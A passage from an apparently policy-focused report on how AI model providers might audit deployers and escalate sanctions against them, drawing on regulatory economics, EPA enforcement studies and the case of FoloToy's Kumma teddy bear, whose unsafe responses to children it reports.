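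Audits of medical records are a closer match. In Japan's national surgical database, auditors averaged 10.0 minutes per case remotely and 13.7 minutes on site, according to *Validation of data quality in a nationwide gastroenterological surgical database*. The time saved is useful only if the remote auditors were as thorough. *Remote audits*, written from the viewpoint of companies that run clinical trials, considers the two methods equally good but does not measure any difference. *Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors* tried remote audits on four distributors but could not compare the results with earlier visits. It called for a study that would.

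Self-assessment did well in one careful comparison. *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality* reports that local staff and visiting auditors at three HIV clinics in Latin America separately checked 8,919 entries in patients' records and reached the same verdict on 94 per cent. But a central office supervised the staff, who were checking research data and had no product at stake. *Lessons learned from over a decade of data audits* recommends self-audits only for sites with auditing experience.

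A deployer that fills in a form alone may be tempted to give flattering answers if it knows that a bad answer may bring an expensive audit. *The use of on-site visits to assess compliance*, a study of hospitals, warns of this risk when people complete questionnaires about their own work.

None of these comparisons involved AI deployers. A provider could run such a comparison by sending auditors to a random sample of the companies that had completed a self-assessment and counting the faults missing from their forms.

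### Who should choose and pay the tutor's auditor

The evidence from Gujarat supports taking the choice of auditor away from the deployer. Each company in tiers 3 and 4 would pay a set fee into a fund, which would pay an auditor drawn at random from an approved list. The fee would have to cover the hours the tests take, since too low a fee encourages auditors to skip them.

The provider is the obvious body to run the draw, but it loses revenue whenever it suspends a customer, so it could quietly drop strict auditors from the list or go easy on its largest deployers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund pay them. It also proposes an oversight board that could require companies to change auditors and discipline auditors that break the rules.

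*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that public appointment of auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but add bureaucracy, which could delay audits and limit their number. Private auditors may also get less access to evidence than a public authority would. The provider's contract could solve this by requiring deployers to admit whichever auditor the outside body picked. That body could choose some auditors from California's planned register of AI auditors.

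A new auditor every year would bring a fresh view of the product but would have to learn it from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this learning takes a lot of work, as it does with a large company's accounts. The tutor could keep the same audit firm for two years, with new people doing the second year's tests.

### How many audits to repeat

Gujarat's figure of 20 per cent is a reasonable starting point, though nobody tested it against other figures. The right share depends on what an auditor gains from a false report and what it loses if caught.

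Let *q* be the share of audits that somebody repeats, *d* the chance that a repeat exposes a false report, *G* the auditor's gain from the false report and *L* its loss if caught. A false report does not pay if:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*

The table assumes that a repeat exposes four false reports in five.

| Share of audits repeated | Chance of exposing one false report | Chance of exposing at least one of five | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
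|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 25 |
| 10% | 8% | 34% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 16% | 58% | 6.25 |
| 50% | 40% | 92% | 2.5 |

If a false report protects a yearly fee of $15,000, an auditor that has 20 per cent of its audits repeated must stand to lose about $94,000 to be deterred. Removal from the approved list would cost any firm with seven such clients that much. If only 5 per cent of audits are repeated, the loss would have to be $375,000, and a small firm might not have that much business to lose. Assigning auditors at random also lowers the gain from a false report, because a lenient auditor no longer wins the next contract, though the company could still offer it a bribe.

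The provider could have 50 per cent of a new auditor's audits repeated, then reduce that share as the auditor's reports held up. The people who repeat the audits should not compete with the auditors for work, since they might go easy on a rival that will later check them. The colleges that repeated audits in Gujarat never competed with the auditors they checked.

### Checking a report with test conversations

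A repeat audit of an AI product can cover only the test conversations, which matter most. The provider can rerun them within a few days, on the same version of the product.

In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. But two conversations with a tutor are never quite alike, so the provider has to allow for chance. Suppose the auditor reports no failures in 300 sessions, and a second tester finds six in another 300. If the tutor's failure rate was the same both times, each failure was equally likely to turn up in either batch, so the chance that all six would be in the second is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If the second tester found only two, the chance would be 25 per cent, which is too high to justify accusing the auditor of misreporting.

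Honest testers can also apply different standards. American drug regulators recorded 170 findings and European regulators recorded 320 when they inspected the same 26 clinical investigators, according to *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*. The second tester should therefore use the auditor's marking guide and list of subjects, and somebody should read both sets of transcripts before the provider penalises the auditor.

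The provider can catch cruder cheating, such as invented sessions, without any new tests. If an auditor claims to have run 300 hour-long sessions, its transcripts should match requests that reached the model at those times. If the auditor ran only 40 sessions and invented the rest, the provider would find no matching requests for the invented ones, even under zero data retention.

Results that cluster near the pass mark also deserve a closer look. If the standard allows three failures in 300 sessions, and one auditor reports two or three for almost every client but never four, the provider should repeat more of that auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues found the same clustering in the soot and dust readings.

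A provider could also test an auditor by planting a fault. Because the provider controls the model's answers, it could send a bad answer only to the auditor's test account, so that no real pupil received it, and then check whether the audit report mentioned it. If the tutor's own filter blocked the answer, the provider would learn nothing about the auditor.

### Whether small deployers can afford it

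Honest audits cost more than dishonest ones. The average fee in Gujarat almost doubled, from $480 to $900, not counting repeat visits. If the tutor's audit costs $15,000 and the provider repeats one audit in five at full price, the repeats add $3,000 per company on average. A large deployer would hardly notice, but a start-up with two employees might give up its product or move to a provider that asks for less.

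The usual reply is that tiers spare small companies, and the figures for the invented scheme partly support this. A tutor needs more than 10,000 users to reach tier 3 on size. At the prices Google's developers first faced, the smallest tutor in that tier would pay between $1.50 and $7.50 per pupil a year. A tutor with 500 pupils would stay in tier 2 and would not have to pay for an outside audit.

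Tier 2 then depends on self-assessment, where the incentive to flatter is strongest. The provider could audit a random 2 per cent of tier 2 companies each year and pay for the audits from the central fund. At $15,000 per audit, this would average $300 a year per tier 2 company, and the fund could collect it through a small charge on API traffic so that the busiest deployers paid most. A company with 500 pupils would know that somebody might check its form, but would not be billed $15,000 if it were selected.

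The reply fails for a small company that has a serious violation and moves to tier 4, where it needs two inspections a year. The fund could pay for the first inspection, but after that the company would have to pay for them itself or stop serving children, and some companies would close.

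## Whether escalating sanctions change behaviour

An honest audit report protects pupils only if the company acts on it. Graded schemes mostly assume that companies will act because they fear the next sanction. Economists and criminologists have studied that assumption for decades in factories, nursing homes and laboratory games. None of their evidence concerns AI deployers, so it applies only by analogy.

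### When breaking a rule pays

The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment* (1968) by the economist Gary Becker, who treated obeying the law as a calculation. If *p* is the chance that an inspector catches a violation, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of obeying the rule, a firm complies when:

*p* × *F* ≥ *c*

Suppose the company behind the homework tutor can save $2,000 a month by leaving flagged conversations unread at weekends. If the provider has a 4 per cent chance of discovering this each month, only a fine of at least $50,000 would deter the company. An enforcer can get the same effect by inspecting more often, but inspectors cost money and a higher fine costs almost nothing. But laws and courts limit fines. Many American states, for example, cap the daily penalty for breaking an environmental rule.

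Firms comply more often than this formula predicts. *Regulatory dealing*, a theoretical paper, describes this puzzle at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the firms it does pursue can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time. The paper's explanation is that the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Two older and better-known explanations are more relevant to graded sanctions. One is that firms care about more than money, and the other is that a firm's record changes how the regulator treats it later.

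### Why the pyramid starts with persuasion

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents the best-known model of escalating sanctions, a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator escalates only while the firm refuses to cooperate and returns to milder measures when the firm reforms, so most cases should end near the base.

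The case for starting gently rests partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He often saw managers agree to costly improvements even though no inspector would have punished them for refusing. Some said they did it because it was the law, others because it was right for the residents. Treating such managers as cheats insults them, and they may stop trying to improve or start fighting the regulator. Businesses that feel persecuted also teach one another how to resist, and the regulator then writes ever more detailed rules to close the loopholes they find.

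Punishment also takes time, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more of it in court than inspecting mines. People also tell friendly inspectors more. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors and heads of nursing take an inspector aside to point out a fault that head office had refused to pay to fix. This may be the part of the argument most useful to an AI provider, which sees little beyond its own traffic. Someone at the tutor company knows whether anyone reads the flagged conversations at weekends, and that person is more likely to tell an auditor who has come to help.

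Persuasion alone fails with a company that cares only about profit. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend *tit for tat*: the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it promptly, and forgives it once it complies again. The political scientist John Scholz had already derived the same strategy from game theory, assuming that firms want only to minimise their costs. Ayres and Braithwaite consider the strategy strong because it suits both greedy and conscientious firms. A regulator often can't tell which kind it faces, and the same manager may be greedy one day and conscientious another.

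Chester Bowles, who helped to run American price controls in the Second World War, concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are his impression, not a measurement. If they were roughly right for AI deployers, a provider would punish a few companies mainly to keep most of the others compliant.

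#### A sanction too severe to use

Many regulators have only one strong power, withdrawing a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that such a regulator is often weaker than it looks. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that officials can justify it only for extraordinary offences, so the station can commit lesser ones with little risk. A provider that could only terminate accounts would have the same problem if a large customer forgot to tell users they were talking to an AI. Intermediate sanctions give the provider penalties it would be willing to use in such cases.

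Ayres and Braithwaite still want a severe sanction at the top, because they expect firms to cooperate more readily when the last step is frightening. They point to a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group of "benign big guns". These agencies had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or taking over a bank, and hardly ever used them. But the study could not measure whether they achieved more than the others. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid or too friendly with the industry.

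The two authors concede that starting with persuasion will sometimes fail. A profit-seeking firm that deals with the regulator only once will cheat, since it has no future relationship to protect. A toymaker that plans to sell a talking bear for one Christmas and then close has little to fear from a stricter audit next year. Limiting the number of users such a company can have before review would work better than any series of escalating sanctions. Some owners also resent instructions so much that they would rather lose the business than comply. Fines don't change their behaviour, so the regulator needs a sanction that stops them from operating.

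### How a firm's record can replace a large fine

The economist Winston Harrington explained the puzzle in 1988 without assuming that firms feel a moral duty to comply. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and fines them lightly, and inspects a second group often and fines them heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the strict one. A firm in the strict group then has a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine, because passing an inspection gives it a chance of moving back.

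Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students, who played firms for small cash payments. In the version that shows the effect most clearly, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars a round, and each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another.

| | Light group | Strict group |
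|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
| What an inspection can lead to | A violator moves to the strict group | A firm that complied has a 90% chance of moving to the light group |

Even in the strict group, the expected fine is $150, less than the $200 cost of compliance. If the regulator inspected everyone half the time and fined violators $300, a firm that cared only about money would never comply.

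Movement between the groups changes the calculation. Consider a firm that cheats in the light group and complies in the strict one. Let *A* be its expected cost over all future rounds if it starts in the light group, and *B* the same cost if it starts in the strict group:

*A* = 0.2 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.2*B* + 0.8*A*)

*B* = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45*A* + 0.55*B*)

The 0.45 is the 50 per cent chance of inspection multiplied by the 90 per cent chance of release. Solving the two equations, and working out the alternatives in the same way, gives these totals:

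| Strategy | Cost if the firm starts in the light group | Cost if it starts in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Never comply | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Cheat in the light group, comply in the strict group | $599 | $877 |

The mixed strategy is cheapest for the firm, so it complies whenever it is in the strict group, even though the fine there would not be enough on its own to make it comply. In the long run it spends about 31 per cent of rounds in that group, and the regulator inspects it in about 29 per cent of rounds. The regulator gets some compliance with fewer inspections than under the fixed scheme, which got none. But the firm still cheats in more than two-thirds of rounds, always while the regulator regards it as trustworthy.

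A firm's chance of leaving the strict group matters as much as the punishment. If passing an inspection there gives it only a 10 per cent chance of release, the mixed strategy costs a firm starting in that group $1,737, compared with $1,500 for never complying, so the firm stops complying. The invented scheme returns a company from tier 4 to tier 3 after two clean inspections, which takes about a year. On this reasoning, a provider that extended the period to five years to look tough could get less compliance from the companies in tier 4.

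The students followed the model only loosely. With these numbers, it predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the strict one, but Cason and Gangadharan observed 11 and 63 per cent. A similar experiment by other researchers found 12 and 75 per cent. Violations rose, as predicted, when compliance cost more or release became less likely, but they rose gradually. Cason and Gangadharan suggest that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time. A provider should therefore not set its sanctions so that compliance is only just more profitable than violation, since many companies would still violate the standards.

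Some regulators behave roughly as Harrington described. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that mills caught in violation were inspected more often for the next three to six months. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites also fitted the model, but inspections had only a small effect on later violations at those sites.

A regulator can increase compliance further by adding a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave, which resembles permanent removal of access. In theory this can cut violations sharply, but it fails if inspectors sometimes mistake innocent firms for offenders, because every firm then eventually ends up in the third group. If a compliant deployer had a 2 per cent chance each year of being permanently removed by mistake, about 18 per cent of them would have lost access after ten years. A provider that relies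 on fallible classifiers therefore needs some way to reinstate firms for the threat to keep working.

Harrington also assumed that firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that the results may not hold without those assumptions. An AI provider would rarely know a deployer's costs, and may not know whether human review costs the tutor company $2,000 or $20,000 a month.

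### What the threat of removal is worth

A similar calculation gives a rule for loss of access. It is an illustration with invented figures, since providers and deployers don't publish the real ones. Let:

- *V* be the value of the business to its owner while it keeps access
- *W* be its value after removal
- *c* be what it saves each month by breaking the rules
- *q* be the chance in any month that the provider detects the violation
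- *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar next month

Assume for now that the provider removes every violator it detects. A company that breaks the rules this month gains *c*. With probability *q* it begins next month with a business worth *W* instead of *V*, and *d* converts that loss to today's money. The company therefore complies if:

*q* × *d* × (*V* − *W*) ≥ *c*

The same condition applies to a company that plans to cheat every month, because it faces the same choice each time. Suppose the business is worth $1,000,000 with access, cheating saves $2,000 a month and *d* is 0.99.

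| What removal does to the company | Loss (*V* − *W*) | Monthly chance of detection needed | Equivalent chance over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the business | $1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Makes it switch provider at a cost of $50,000 | $50,000 | 4% | 39% |
| Makes it switch provider at a cost of $2,000 | $2,000 | Over 100%, so impossible | None is enough |

Even weak monitoring will deter the company if it can't survive without this provider's model. But if it can replace the model for $2,000, it gains as much from one month of cheating as removal would cost, and no amount of auditing will deter it. FoloToy still advertised an OpenAI model after OpenAI had cut it off, so losing access evidently didn't end its business.

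In the middle row, audits determine whether the company does better by complying or cheating. One unpredictable audit a year gives the company about an 8 per cent chance of being caught each month if the auditor always finds the fault, which is enough to deter cheating. If the auditor finds it only one time in three, the chance falls below 3 per cent and the company does better by cheating.

Two changes make the rule more realistic, and both weaken the threat. One is that providers will not remove every violator they catch. If the provider removes only one in five, the company in the middle row complies only if the monthly chance of detection reaches about 20 per cent. This is the same problem as with the television licence, and it is why a provider that rarely removes anyone needs lesser sanctions that it will use.

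Providers also make mistakes. Let *f* be the monthly chance that the provider wrongly removes a company that has obeyed the rules. The company runs that risk however it behaves, so only the difference between *q* and *f* rewards compliance:

(*q* − *f*) × *d* × (*V* − *W*) ≥ *c*

If *f* is 1 per cent and the loss is still $50,000, *q* has to be 5 per cent instead of 4. A provider that removed innocent and guilty companies equally often would deter nobody, however many it removed.

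A provider can raise *q* through better audits, but it has little control over *W*, which depends mainly on what its competitors sell and whom they accept. A shared register of removed companies would lower *W* for all of them.

### Escalating fines for air pollution

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of escalating enforcement of American air pollution law. The EPA and the states class each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a *high priority violator*. Plants become high priority violators through serious or repeated violations. They then face more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and can leave the class only by resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

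In the earlier working paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe how escalating sanctions worked at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the leak that followed made the refinery a high priority violator. In 2012, the refinery was fined double the usual amount for a minor release much like earlier ones. It made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

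The data cover 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly records. About 88 per cent of the plants were never out of compliance.

| Status of the plant | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter | Quarters in which the plant invested in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
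| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

The table alone can't show that escalation works, because high priority violators may be worse polluters with more to fix. The EPA also never switched escalation off for some plants as a comparison. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model of a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest now or keep risking inspections and fines. They used the plants' actual choices to infer how much each outcome cost the plants. In the simpler version of the model, an investment was equivalent to $480,000 in fines, and each quarter as a high priority violator was equivalent to a $10,900 fine, on top of the fines the plant actually paid. They then simulated what the plants would do under other rules.

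In their published paper, Blundell and colleagues estimate that damage from pollution would have been 164 per cent higher if the EPA had fined all violators alike and collected the same total. To hold the damage steady without escalation, the EPA would have had to impose 519 per cent more in fines. In the working paper's simulation, where the figures differ slightly, removing escalation raised the share of plants in high priority status from 1.3 to 30 per cent. Plants that found investment expensive put it off, because staying in violation no longer cost them more as time passed.

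Making the top sanction harsher had much less effect. When Blundell and colleagues doubled the fines for high priority violators in their simulation, damage fell by less than 3 per cent. The existing fines were already about 13 times as high for these violators as for regular ones. A provider might likewise gain more from a clear difference between its second and third steps than from a harsher last step.

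The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the model lets the costs of investment and enforcement differ between plants. The large figures come from the version that does. In the version that gives all plants the same costs, removing escalation raises pollution damage by only about 21 per cent. Blundell and colleagues prefer the first version because it matches how often real plants invested again after an earlier investment. The difference between the two versions also suggests that escalation can be most useful where firms' costs differ, which partly answers Raymond's doubt. Both simulations without escalation also removed the direct harm of being a high priority violator, such as damage to a plant's reputation, so they measure more than the effect of losing the higher fines.

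Two differences make the result less encouraging for AI. Unlike a refinery, which can't choose its regulator, a deployer may be able to switch providers. The model also depends on plants knowing how the regulator will respond to their record. The EPA publishes its penalty policies and its criteria for high priority status, but a deployer can't tell from Anthropic's one-sentence list of possible measures what would follow a second violation.

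Publicity could narrow that gap. Shimshack and Ward found that differences in enforcement help explain why plants' discharges vary. They assume that a plant revises its view of how strict a regulator is when it sees the regulator punish another plant in the same state, and sets its own discharges partly on that basis. If deployers learn the same way, a provider that suspends companies privately affects only those companies. It could publish its actions without naming the companies and still show other deployers what to expect.

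### How well the pyramid has stood up

The air pollution study supports escalating penalties, but it doesn't test the claim that persuasion should come first, which has less support. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observed that researchers had gathered plenty of evidence for the ideas behind the theory but had rarely tested the theory as a whole. Measurement is part of the problem, because "responsive" can mean strict tit for tat or a longer effort to repair relations with the offender, and the two lead to different predictions. *Responsive regulation (4)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) examined whether the approach works, and narrowed more than 1,000 journal articles that cite the book to 30.

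*Responsive regulation*, a page on Braithwaite's website, lists several later publications as evidence that the approach is effective, including a systematic review of ways to deter corporate crime. Braithwaite co-developed the theory, so his selection needs an independent check. Short and colleagues found that factories improved more under cooperative, well-trained auditors, which also fits the theory, though those auditors had no pyramid of sanctions to draw on.

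*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) reports that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out. It suggests that the pyramid became popular with inspectors partly because it endorses the professional discretion they want. AI providers should be wary of relying on such discretion. It helps an experienced inspector who knows a factory well, but a provider's staff may know a deployer only as an account number and a list of flagged requests.

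It is sometimes better to start with strict enforcement and relax it later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who did this when new energy-efficiency rules came in, becoming more flexible once they knew the firms, their attitudes and their plans for compliance. This reduced uncertainty about what the rules required and let both sides get used to them. The same approach suits a new AI product for children, since the provider knows nothing about the company and an early failure could hurt a pupil. The provider would begin with a low limit on users and frequent tests, then relax both as the company's record grew. For ordinary business products, enforcement could still start with a friendly letter.

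### Companies that wait for the warning

When the first sanction is a warning, a company has an incentive to break the rules until it is warned. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a version of this objection by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, who showed that a rational firm may delay even when it expects to comply eventually, because delay postpones the cost of compliance and negotiation may reduce it.

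The company behind the tutor saves $2,000 a month by leaving flagged conversations unread at weekends. With a 4 per cent chance of detection each month, it can expect to continue for about 25 months and save about $50,000 before it is caught. When the warning comes, it hires a weekend reviewer within 14 days and pays no penalty. The threat of removal never affects the company, because it always complies before removal would apply.

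Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the pyramid punishes delay. A firm that resists moves up to heavier penalties and more frequent inspections, and outsiders such as trade unions may start to watch it. This is a good answer for a firm that delays after a warning, but a weaker one for a firm that repairs the fault as soon as anybody notices, since it never moves up the pyramid.

To deter that company, the first finding must itself cost it money. The rule for loss of access still works if we replace *V* − *W* with the cost of being caught. At a 4 per cent chance of detection, a first finding would have to cost the company about $50,000. The invented scheme moves a company up a tier if it knew of a fault and kept quiet. If that means one extra $15,000 audit the following year, it deters the company only where the monthly chance of detection is at least 13 per cent. The scheme is therefore too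 lenient towards a patient violator that hides its faults well.

The EPA includes in each fine the economic benefit that the plant gained from the violation, so a plant that delayed compliance for two years owes more than one that delayed for a month. A provider that doesn't fine its customers can audit their earlier conduct instead. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by James Alm and colleagues on tax reporting. People complied more when a failed audit led to audits of earlier years than when it led only to audits of later years, which let them cheat until they were caught and then behave until the extra audits ended.

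An auditor who finds one unread weekend at the tutor company could therefore check every weekend since the last audit. A fault that began last week would bring a warning. One that had lasted a year would bring a limit on new pupils without a warning first, and the longer record would count against the company next time. Under zero data retention the company keeps its own logs, so the contract would have to require it to preserve them and count any missing month as a month of violation.

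The length of a violation doesn't show whether a company knew about it and waited to fix it. A filter may fail unnoticed for a year in a careful business, and Ayres and Braithwaite warn that treating an honest mistake as cheating turns a cooperative firm into an opponent. Missed weekend reviews are easier to judge because someone chose how to staff the weekend. An auditor can ask to see the staff rota and the emails about it before deciding where on the ladder of sanctions the company should start.

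## Whether losing access stops an unsafe product

The threat of losing access to a provider's model, the most severe penalty, does little to enforce safety standards if a company can keep selling the same product without that model. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, in November 2025, and the bear was back on sale ten days later.

### The Kumma bear

Kumma cost $99, shipped from China and had no stated age range. It sent a child's words over the internet to a chatbot. The default was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could pick other models on a FoloToy web page.

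PIRG's report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 13 November 2025) compared the Kumma bear with two other talking toys, which mostly changed the subject or told the tester to ask a grown-up. Running on GPT-4o, Kumma explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised the child to ask an adult. Running on a model from the French company Mistral, it gave four steps for lighting a match. Kumma also talked about sex at length, and CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* reports that it kept raising sexual subjects that the testers had not mentioned.

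Press accounts disagree about which model produced which responses. Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids*, attributes the advice on knives and pills to Mistral's model, but PIRG's own report is more reliable because PIRG ran the tests. Either way, the match-lighting instructions did not come from OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could not have stopped them by cutting off FoloToy's access.

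On 14 November OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma but now withdrew its whole range, according to Futurism. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that it was carrying out an internal safety audit. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, as Harding notes, so outsiders could not tell how long it would last or what FoloToy had to do to end it.

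On Monday 24 November FoloToy announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week" of review and testing. Its statement lists the internal audit, stronger content filters and new safety rules sent out through its cloud system. Because the rules run in the cloud, they presumably also reached bears already sold. FoloToy did not name any outside body that had checked the audit, and it did not publish the tests or the results. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side" but that what mattered was whether the toys performed better.

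#### Which model the bear used next

Reporters who looked at FoloToy's website that week found three different descriptions of the AI behind its toys. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that the site described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of GPT-5.1 on the menu where owners choose a model, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. By Thursday 27 November, the site described the bear as running on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* (2025).

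Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed that FoloToy's access was reinstated, and it probably wasn't, since OpenAI later told PIRG that it was still revoked. The line about GPT-4o may have been out of date. Coze is the most likely of the three, but it is a tool for building chatbots, not a model, so confirming its use would still not show which model the children were talking to.

#### Whether the suspension made the bear safer

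FoloToy's bear did improve, and PIRG reported in December that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. The improvement in its conversations lasted into PIRG's 2026 tests. It is less clear whether the bear stopped telling users where to find dangerous objects. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives* reports that the researchers thought the returned bear behaved better, but also quotes them as finding that every toy, including FoloToy's, had told them where to find such objects. They may have been describing the bear as it was before the audit.

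It is hard to judge how much of this was due to OpenAI. Within two weeks FoloToy had suffered worldwide bad publicity, lost its main model, stopped its sales, rewritten its filters and apparently changed its chatbot supplier. FoloToy's own account mentions PIRG's findings but not OpenAI. Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* reports that FoloToy boasted of being the only one of the three toymakers to suspend sales voluntarily, though a company in its position would naturally prefer that version of events.

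The Alilo bunny is a rough comparison. PIRG criticised it in similar terms a month later, but OpenAI could find no account to suspend, and a year on the bunny was still giving sexually explicit answers. This fits the idea that losing access helps, but two toys from two companies are too few to show whether it does.

No public authority had to approve the bear before it went back on sale. Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, later wrote to FoloToy and five other toymakers to ask what safeguards they had. A letter published in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* called on the companies to publish their replies.

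### How a product survives removal

FoloToy had little need to look for a new supplier. Before the suspension, its documentation claimed that buyers could choose among models from more than 20 companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to Futurism. A toymaker that offers such a choice can replace any one provider with little extra work. Even a product built around a single model can often switch easily, because many companies accept requests in much the same format. An engineer changes the address and the key and adjusts the system prompt. A careful company also repeats its safety tests.

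A company in a hurry to restore its sales may skip those tests. Its new provider also starts without the evidence the old one had. Coze's staff could have learned about Kumma from the newspapers, but few deployers are well known, and most suspensions never reach the press.

A business that loses its direct account with a provider may also be able to buy the same model through a cloud company or reseller that has its own customer contracts and sign-up checks. The provider can prevent this by giving its distributors the names of the businesses it has removed and requiring them to refuse those customers. This is much simpler than sharing names with competitors, because the provider already has a contract with every authorised distributor.

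A removed business may return to the same provider under another name. Anthropic's rules forbid this, but the ban does little where, as PIRG found, an email address and a card number are enough to sign up. Checking who owns and pays for an account would stop the simpler attempts, but not a deployer that has somebody else apply on its behalf. The provider might still recognise the product from its system prompt.

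Loss of access is hardest to enforce when a product uses an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot monitor the traffic through an API or close the company's account. It may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it would have to enforce the licence in court, one company at a time. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, three months before it suspended FoloToy, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop.

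Removing a company's access can leave users worse off, because a deployer that moves to an open-weight model is no longer subject to the provider's classifiers or audits and can retrain the model to refuse less. A milder version of this problem arose with FoloToy's bear, which let owners choose its model from a menu. When an owner switched from GPT-4o to the Mistral model, the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match. A provider that is fairly sure a company will replace its model within days should consider whether a limited account with a strict filter would protect children better than no account. If the company has shown that it intends to evade every safeguard, the provider should probably still remove its access.

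### How much worse the replacement is

How much losing access hurts a business depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind on average, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. In late 2024 it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank that fast, and both predate the models on sale in late 2026. The gap also widens when a new closed model comes out and narrows when an open one catches up.

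For most deployers, access to the most advanced models matters less than whether a cheaper or older one is good enough. A toy that tells stories to a four-year-old does not need a better model than GPT-4o, which was eighteen months old when OpenAI suspended FoloToy. By then, several open-weight models equalled or beat GPT-4o on standard tests.

The costs below are judgments, not measurements.

| Product | What the deployer loses with its provider | How costly the loss is |
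|---|---|---|
| A talking toy | An ordinary model that many companies can match | Slight |
| A homework tutor sold to schools | Prompts and tests designed around one model, and perhaps the schools' approval | Moderate, and mostly temporary |
| A product built on a model that the deployer fine-tuned through the API | The fine-tuned model, which stays on the provider's servers | High until it has trained another |
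| A tool that finds obscure security flaws in large programs | Skills that perhaps only the newest closed models have | High until a model it can still obtain catches up |

A toy bear can do harm even with a mediocre model, so losing the best one neither ruins the toymaker nor makes the toy safe, which is a problem for a scheme that aims to protect children. With cyberattacks and biological weapons, however, the danger rises with the model's ability. Someone who loses a frontier model and turns to an open one becomes less dangerous by roughly the size of the gap between the two. If the open model is three months behind, removal gives defenders about three months to repair the flaws that a stronger model would find.

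Even a short gap can hurt a firm commercially. If its rivals all have the newest model, it may lose customers within a quarter, and customers such as banks and hospitals may insist on a supplier they know. Firms in these positions have the most to lose from removal, but most of them have lawyers and compliance staff and would probably have fixed the fault after the first warning.

### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

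One remedy is for providers to tell one another which companies they have removed, which would make removal more damaging to a company like FoloToy. They could model this on the Mastercard database that banks check before they accept a new shop. Entries in that database normally last five years.

The database is called MATCH, short for Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants. A bank that closes a shop's card account must add the shop to the database within five days if it has reason to believe that any of about a dozen conditions applies. The conditions include a theft of card data from the shop, a fraud conviction, passing another business's payments through the account, insolvency, and failure to meet the card industry's security standard.

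Some of the conditions have numerical thresholds. The rule on disputed payments applies to a shop if, in a single month, banks reversed more than 1 per cent of its Mastercard sales and the reversals totalled at least $5,000. A small shop could meet both thresholds because of one bad batch of orders.

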